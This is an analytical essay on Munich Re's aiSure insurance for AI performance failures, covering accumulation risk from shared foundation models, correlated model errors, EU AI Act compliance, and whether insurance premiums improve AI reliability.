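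Neither the white paper nor the current product page mentions AI agents, which carry out tasks themselves, such as making payments or changing files. Urosevic reports in *Insurers brace for 'silent AI' exposures as underwriting methods evolve* that when an audience member at a Canadian insurance conference asked Berger about agents, he replied that AI with a real-world impact brings real-world risk, and that insurers can price AI from test data. Munich Re has written about agents as tools for cyberattack and defence, but in a report on cyber insurance, according to Wells (2026) in *Agentic AI poised to shape both offensive and defensive cyber measures*.

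An agent with a narrow task might still fit the existing cover. Mosaic's version pays for "defined AI performance failures", according to Mixides (2026), in *Mosaic and Munich Re introduce AI-specific insurance for developers*. Failures are easy to define for an agent that only pays invoices, but an agent that chooses its own way through a long task can fail in ways nobody listed. Agents also change quickly. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) say the length of task that agents can complete alone doubles roughly every four months, too fast for models that rely on past claims. Like Berger, they want insurers to use test results instead. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells insurance for agents.

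In 2024 Munich Re advertised cover against AI "going rogue", by which it meant ordinary errors and discrimination. The product page describes aiSure as suited to frequent, small losses and contrasts it with policies against catastrophic loss. Munich Re takes no position there or in the white paper on whether anyone could insure a catastrophe caused by AI. Trout and colleagues think biological attacks, the collapse of critical infrastructure and loss of control over AI would need other arrangements. They suggest government support, a mutual insurer for the developers of the most advanced models, and catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if the disaster happens.

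### Accumulation risk

A risk can meet all three of Munich Re's conditions for each client and still be dangerous to an insurer with many clients. Suppose an insurer sells 100 policies, each with a 5% chance of a $10,000 loss from data drift. The expected total loss is 100 × 0.05 × $10,000, or $50,000, whether or not the losses are related. But if either all the models drift or none do, the insurer has a 5% chance of losing $1 million.

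| How the models drift | Expected total loss | Chance of any loss | Loss to prepare for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | $50,000 | 99.4% | $110,000 |
| In four independent groups of 25 | $50,000 | 18.5% | $500,000 |
| All together | $50,000 | 5% | $1,000,000 |

The last column gives the amount that losses would exceed in fewer than one year in 200, the standard behind European capital rules for insurers. The insurer needs to have about nine times as much money available if all the models drift together as it does if they drift independently. At $50,000 a year, the insurer would need 20 years to collect $1 million in premiums.

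A property insurer can spread its risk by insuring houses in different places. But spreading AI policies across countries and industries helps less if the clients all use the same foundation model. Berger compared this problem with natural catastrophes and cyberattacks, according to Urosevic. As an example, Berger told Willard that if a foundation model tends to reproduce copyrighted images, the applications built on it may too.

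Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, tried to measure how strongly models' errors go together. Li and Sarna work at Munich Re and Lin at its subsidiary HSB. For two models f₁ and f₂ that predict a number, they calculated

ρ = Corr(Y − f₁(X), Y − f₂(X))

This is Pearson's correlation between the two models' errors on the same cases. It is 0 if the errors have no linear relation and 1 if they have a perfect positive linear relation. For models that choose between categories, the paper uses a related measure called φK.

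They first trained different types of model on the same data. On Californian house prices, every pair of models had positively correlated errors, with some correlations above 0.7, which the authors consider strong. On photographs of common objects, similar types of model again made similar errors, but the errors of some very different types were only weakly correlated. Correlations were more widespread among language models fine-tuned, or trained further, on financial news. The authors attribute this to the models' shared basic design.

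They also trained eight house-price models of the same type, leaving a different variable out of each. Their errors were still moderately to strongly correlated. The correlation was strongest when the missing variable was a minor one, such as the age of the housing, because the models still had location and income. Two companies that use slightly different data may therefore end up with almost the same model.

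In the last experiment, Li and colleagues fine-tuned eight image foundation models and eight language foundation models, each for four tasks. An image model with few errors on one task usually had few on the others. Among the language models, performance was correlated across three tasks about sentiment and emotion, but was less closely related to performance on sorting news by topic.

This last result is weaker evidence of accumulation risk than it looks, because it shows that some foundation models are better than others across several tasks, which an insurer can find out beforehand and include in the price. Accumulation depends on whether applications get worse at the same time, for example after an update, and the experiment didn't test that. The house-price results are more worrying because, if models share weaknesses, a change that brings more of the difficult cases will hurt all of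 them, even if they have different customers.

The experiments were also small, with image models trained on 2,000 pictures and tested on 500. The models were deliberately not optimised for accuracy, partly to get more variation in the errors. Better models would make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones might be on the hardest cases, which every model gets wrong. It is therefore unclear whether errors would be more or less correlated in commercial models.

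Von Gablenz says in an interview published by Munich Re that the company uses such research to develop its accumulation controls, but he doesn't describe them. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) infer from public material that Munich Re limits the payout per guarantee, charges by volume and requires regular reports. The payout limit caps each loss but not the number of customers who claim at once.

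Leung and colleagues also suggest that clients reduce their dependence on a single foundation model provider. This could halve the loss the insurer has to prepare for, as the middle row of the table shows for four independent groups. But Trout and colleagues report that three providers account for over 80% of deployments, and different providers' models may share weaknesses. They recommend that insurers exclude losses from failures at these providers for now. This is much stricter than pausing or adjusting the cover, as Munich Re does, and it would leave a chatbot developer without insurance for a failure it cannot control.

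### What outside analysts consider insurable

Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. They found that several insurers explicitly cover hallucinations, copyright infringement, leaks of sensitive information, drift and bias. No product covered the losses that accumulate when one foundation model's failure affects many insured companies, and they consider this accumulation the only really new insurability problem. They counted 12 threats that aiSure covers, compared with 44 for AIUC's policy and 30 for Armilla's. They found no public information on whether aiSure covers any of ten threats specific to agents.

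These counts are generous, because the authors treat a threat as covered if an insurer's public description names it or seems broad enough to include it. For example, they credit aiSure with covering prompt injection, in which an attacker uses crafted text to make a model misbehave. But Munich Re refers to performance failures "that aren't caused by malicious attacks" in its description of the partnership with iTOO.

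Leung and colleagues also judge that losses from drift are independent enough to insure. This seems too optimistic, since the COVID lockdowns changed card payments for many banks at once. In a companion study of 3,054 public AI incidents, they found none involving drift. But companies have little reason to publicise such losses, and one claim Berger described was a clear case of drift.

Jia and colleagues assessed generative AI against nine traditional criteria for insurability. The most serious difficulties were the size of the largest possible loss, the size of the average loss, and clients knowing more about their systems than insurers do. The researchers consider traditional AI easier to insure because its tasks are narrower and its risks more predictable. Most of the clients Munich Re names use this kind of AI.

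In their survey of 600 people involved in buying corporate insurance, more than half wanted cover for cybersecurity risks from generative AI, followed by liability to customers and suppliers, disruption to their own operations, and copyright infringement. Companies that had suffered severe AI failures were more interested in insurance, but frequent minor failures did not necessarily increase demand. The small, frequent losses that suit aiSure are the easiest to price, but buyers seem to worry more about large ones.

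## How insuring performance differs from regulatory compliance

A company can insure its model's error rate and still have no legal right to sell the model. Munich Re estimates how often a model will miss an agreed standard and what that will cost. Regulators also care about people outside the contract, such as a loan applicant the model rejects. The European Union's AI Act is a good comparison because it covers many industries and sets accuracy requirements.

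The Act bans a few uses of AI and sets detailed rules for others, classed as high-risk. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, describes these as uses that can seriously endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. Examples are software that sorts job applications, credit scoring that can deny someone a loan, and safety components in robot-assisted surgery.

The Act's high-risk rules do not apply yet. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems on the market before those dates are mostly exempt unless their design later changes significantly. Munich Re, by contrast, can re-examine an old model at each yearly renewal.

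| | aiSure's performance cover | EU rules for high-risk AI |
|---|---|---|
| What the check examines | How often the model will miss a standard, and the cost | Risks to health, safety and fundamental rights |
| Who sets the standard | Munich Re and the client | Lawmakers and standards bodies, with much left to the company |
| Who does the checking | Munich Re | Often the company itself, under public supervision |
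| Whom it protects | The policyholder and, through a guarantee, its customers | Anyone the system affects |
| Is it compulsory? | No | Yes, for high-risk systems |
| What follows a failure | Compensation | Corrections, removal from the market or a fine |

### What the Act requires

The EU AI Act sets no maximum error rate. Its *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" and perform consistently throughout their lives. The provider must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how accuracy was measured. To write a policy, however, an insurer needs a specific number, such as 99% of frauds caught.

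Technical standards should eventually make the requirements more precise. A company that follows the official European standards can presume that it complies with the matching parts of the Act. But the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 only one standard had come out, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated that month. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, also identify legal shortcomings in the provisions on robustness, which concern how well a system copes with errors and changing conditions.

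Accuracy is only one of the requirements. A provider must also manage risks through a continuous process that leaves only acceptable risk, according to *Article 9* on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The German engineering association VDE explains that the provider may not put the system on the market if the remaining risk is not acceptable. Lawyers still have to work out what this means in practice, and the legal article *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* proposes tests for deciding which safeguards are appropriate.

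The duty to reduce risk under Article 9 of the EU AI Act differs from an insurer's reasoning about cost. Suppose a fix costs €1 million and would save €200,000 in compensation over the model's life. A vendor that only has a guarantee to honour would do better to skip the fix and pay the compensation. Article 9, in the text reproduced by the data protection firm DATUREX, requires the provider to reduce risks "in as far as technically feasible" through design and development. The provider can't simply compare the price of the fix with the compensation, at least where health, safety or fundamental rights are at stake.

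Munich Re's check is voluntary, but it is stricter than the regulatory one in one respect, because Munich Re is an outside assessor and loses money if its assessment is too optimistic. Providers of recruitment and credit-scoring systems assess their own compliance before they sell them, though authorities can investigate later. Under the regulations, outside assessors mainly check biometric systems and AI in regulated products.

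Many of the models Munich Re insures probably fall outside the high-risk rules. The Act's entry on credit scoring exempts systems that detect financial fraud, which was aiSure's first use. The 2026 amendment clarified that AI does not count as a safety component if it only handles quality control unrelated to safety. Software that looks for scratches on new cars would therefore not be high-risk on that ground, even if its mistakes cost the manufacturer large sums.

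*Article 99* allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaches of a provider's or user's duties. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two, and the 2026 amendment extended this to somewhat larger firms. A start-up with €2 million in turnover could therefore be fined at most €60,000 under this provision, but it might owe its customers far more under a performance guarantee.

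### When a model passes only one check

Suppose a vendor sells a new credit-scoring model in 2028. The instructions state that 3% of the borrowers it approved in testing defaulted within a year, and the vendor guarantees a lender that this rate will not exceed 3.5%. The lender makes 10,000 loans, borrowers' circumstances change, and 4% default, which is 50 more defaults than the guarantee allows. If the vendor has promised €5,000 for each excess default, it owes the lender €250,000, which its insurer reimburses.

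The vendor used suitable data, declared the model's accuracy, managed the risks and monitored the results, so it may have complied with the Act throughout. A severe or lasting decline in performance could breach Article 15's requirement of consistent performance, but the article sets no threshold for the size of the decline.

Now suppose only 3% of borrowers default, so the vendor owes nothing. The training data contained very few recent immigrants, and the model rejects nearly all who apply, including many who would have repaid. The guarantee counts only defaults among approved borrowers, so it doesn't include these mistaken rejections.

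The vendor may still have broken the law. The EU AI Act requires training data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible, according to the law firm CMS's *EU AI Act Questions and Answers*. The rejected applicants might also sue the lender for discrimination. aiSure's liability cover could apply to that lawsuit, but the performance cover would pay nothing because the model met its standard.

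A better guarantee could also count creditworthy applicants whom the model rejects. But the lender never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, so this error rate is much harder to measure. An insurer has good commercial reasons to leave these errors out, even though they may matter most to applicants.

### CertAI and trustworthiness

Munich Re once sold a separate service, CertAI, that was closer to a compliance check. It assessed AI systems for fairness, transparency, robustness, security, data handling and human control. ProgramBusiness reported that Munich Re developed it with CertX, a Swiss certification company in which it had bought a stake in late 2021, and that the research institute Fraunhofer IAIS was also a partner. It is unclear whether CertAI still operates. Munich Re's current web page of AI white papers and research does not mention it.

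ProgramBusiness described CertAI as a test of whether a system meets the requirements for trustworthy AI, while aiSure covers the cost when the system performs worse than promised. Robustness matters for both, but an accurate credit model can still be opaque or handle personal data poorly, so a company might reasonably buy both services.

A validation service doesn't pay for a customer's losses if its assessment is wrong. Trout and colleagues consider this a general weakness of companies that audit and certify AI, because their financial stake is small compared with the risk they assess. An insurer has more at stake, but only in the losses its policy covers. Munich Re would have had a financial reason to get the credit model's default rate right, but much less reason to examine its privacy safeguards.

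### What Munich Re says about regulation

Von Gablenz, who heads Munich Re's AI team, sees premiums as a form of "soft regulation" that signals a model's quality, according to Munich Re's summary of his interview with *China Banking and Insurance News*. On this view, a vendor with an unreliable model will get an expensive quote, or none, and learn that something is wrong.

The premium is a less clear signal of a model's quality to everyone else, because it also depends on the promised standard and the compensation. If two vendors sell identical fraud detectors but one pays $1,000 for each excess miss and the other $500, the first should pay about twice as much for its insurance. A customer who saw only the premiums might wrongly conclude that the first vendor's model was worse. Customers may not see the premium at all, only that the vendor has insurance.

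In *Insuring Generative AI*, Munich Re went further and suggested that insurers' risk assessments could produce industry standards and make AI safer "without unnecessary overregulation". An insurer would naturally favor this argument, but others also worry about overregulation. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the AI Act overregulates high-risk systems and that the 2026 amendment mainly gave the EU more time.

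So far, aiSure's thresholds are private agreements about particular models. They could become the basis of an industry standard if Munich Re published its tests and results, but doing so would reveal some of what it knows about pricing. A standard would also require insurers and vendors to agree on definitions, which they currently negotiate case by case.

Munich Re also needs the law to become clearer. In the same white paper, it expects court decisions to help insurers estimate how often discrimination claims will succeed and how much they will cost. It expects regulation to help too, by ruling out some uses of AI and setting conditions for others. The company hoped to expand from performance cover to full liability insurance as the law became more certain. In *Mind the Gap*, Munich Re points to cyber insurance, where clearer regulation led companies to adopt standard procedures and simplified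 underwriting. The delay to the EU's high-risk rules may therefore relieve some of Munich Re's clients but make their liability harder to price.

In Emerj's *Global AI Regulations and Their Impact on Industry Leaders*, Berger, von Gablenz's predecessor, said the EU sets rules before problems occur, while US law often develops through court cases. Complying with both systems is more burdensome for international companies, but he thought it also encouraged them to think more clearly about risk. His contrast is slightly oversimplified, since European courts will have to interpret the AI Act and American regulators already penalise companies for what their AI does.

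Berger used a Canadian case to show how a ruling can settle who is responsible. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a discount after booking. The airline refused to pay, but a tribunal ordered it to honour the discount. According to *Mind the Gap*, the chatbot had included a link to the correct policy, but the airline could not show why the passenger should have distrusted the chatbot's answer. Insurers can learn from the ruling that a link to the right information may not protect a client.

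Berger advised companies to decide how much risk they can tolerate, do more than regulation requires where necessary, and then consider insuring the remaining risk. This advice is sensible regardless of any interest in selling insurance. In the lending example, the vendor faced a €250,000 bill despite legal compliance.

### Whether premiums make AI safer

Insurance could improve AI by making unreliable models more expensive to use. Berger said in Emerj's *AI Regulation and Risk Management in 2024* that a company can include the premium in its budget and may choose another model that does the same job with less risk. Berger also said companies had asked Munich Re which techniques would make their models insurable. This suggests the prospect of insurance influences some developers before they buy a policy.

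The incentive may be small, though. In the earlier fraud example, a 5% chance of drift gave the 99% guarantee an expected cost of about $530 a year. If better monitoring cut that chance to 2%, the expected cost would fall to about $230, a saving too small to justify hiring an engineer. The incentive grows with the compensation at stake, and the vendor may care far more about losing customers than about the premium.

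A vendor can also reduce its premium by promising less. In the same example, lowering the promised catch rate from 99% to 98% cuts the expected cost to almost nothing, even though the model stays the same. Customers can resist this by comparing guarantees, but only if they understand the numbers and have other vendors to choose from.

Because aiSure is voluntary, the companies with the worst models can go without it. Customers could demand insurance, which would make it hard for an uninsured vendor to compete. A bank buying a fraud detector is more likely to do this than a person applying for a job. The applicant doesn't choose the screening software and may not know that the employer uses any.

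Harm to outsiders affects the premium only if the policyholder may have to pay for it. With liability cover, the premium reflects some of this harm, since the insurer pays when outsiders win in court. But people who never learn why a model rejected them are unlikely to sue. Stricter liability or easier access to evidence would give insurers more reason to account for harm to these people.

Insurance may make a company less careful, which economists call moral hazard. A vendor whose insurer reimburses every payment under a guarantee has less reason to fix the model before the policy ends. Its customer may also stop checking the output. Munich Re can respond by monitoring the model, limiting the payout and raising the price at renewal. These measures reduce the problem, but a higher renewal price will do little to influence a vendor that plans to retire its model next year.

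*Mind the Gap* reports that most US states do not let insurance pay statutory fines that are meant to punish rather than repair harm. Courts decide which kind a fine is from the facts, the policy wording and the state's rules. aiSure may therefore be unable to pay some of the regulatory fines mentioned on its product page. The restriction keeps companies from passing their punishment on to an insurer, but it also gives the insurer less reason to check for the conduct that leads to such fines, so regulators have to police it themselves.

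Trout and colleagues are much more optimistic about insurers' influence on safety. Trout's employer sells insurance for AI agents, and the co-authors include staff of the insurers QBE and Generali and the broker Aon. These companies could all gain from a larger AI insurance market. Other co-authors work at universities, research institutes and AI developers. Trout endorses every claim in the paper, but the co-authors may not.

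The paper's main evidence is historical. US insurers helped found Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to test electrical equipment for fire hazards, and lawmakers later adopted its standards. After the Second World War, insurers set up an institute that rated cars for crash safety and lobbied for compulsory airbags. Workplace injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945, while insurers' inspectors and engineers were helping to make factories safer.

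These examples make it plausible that insurers can improve safety, but in most of them the insurers did much more than charge a premium. They paid for research, inspected workplaces and wrote standards. The fall in workplace injuries also came after the law had clarified employers' liability and made insurance compulsory. Better machinery contributed too, and the paper does not separate its effect from that of insurance. This history is stronger evidence for having insurers work alongside regulators than for replacing regulation with voluntary premiums.

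Trout and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that insurers already know which companies are careful. They cite a survey in which nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately. In another survey, only one in five businesses said they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The surveys asked different people different questions, so the gap may be smaller than it looks. But many of those underwriters had probably never tested their clients' models, whereas Munich Re tests a model before insuring it.

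No published figures appear to show whether aiSure has made its clients' models more reliable. A simple comparison of insured and uninsured models would probably favour the insured ones even if insurance had changed nothing, because Munich Re turns away models it cannot assess. A more useful study would track error rates before and after companies bought cover, and compare them with those of similar companies that applied at the same time but didn't buy. Munich Re may already have some of this data, since it examines models before insuring them and monitors them afterwards.
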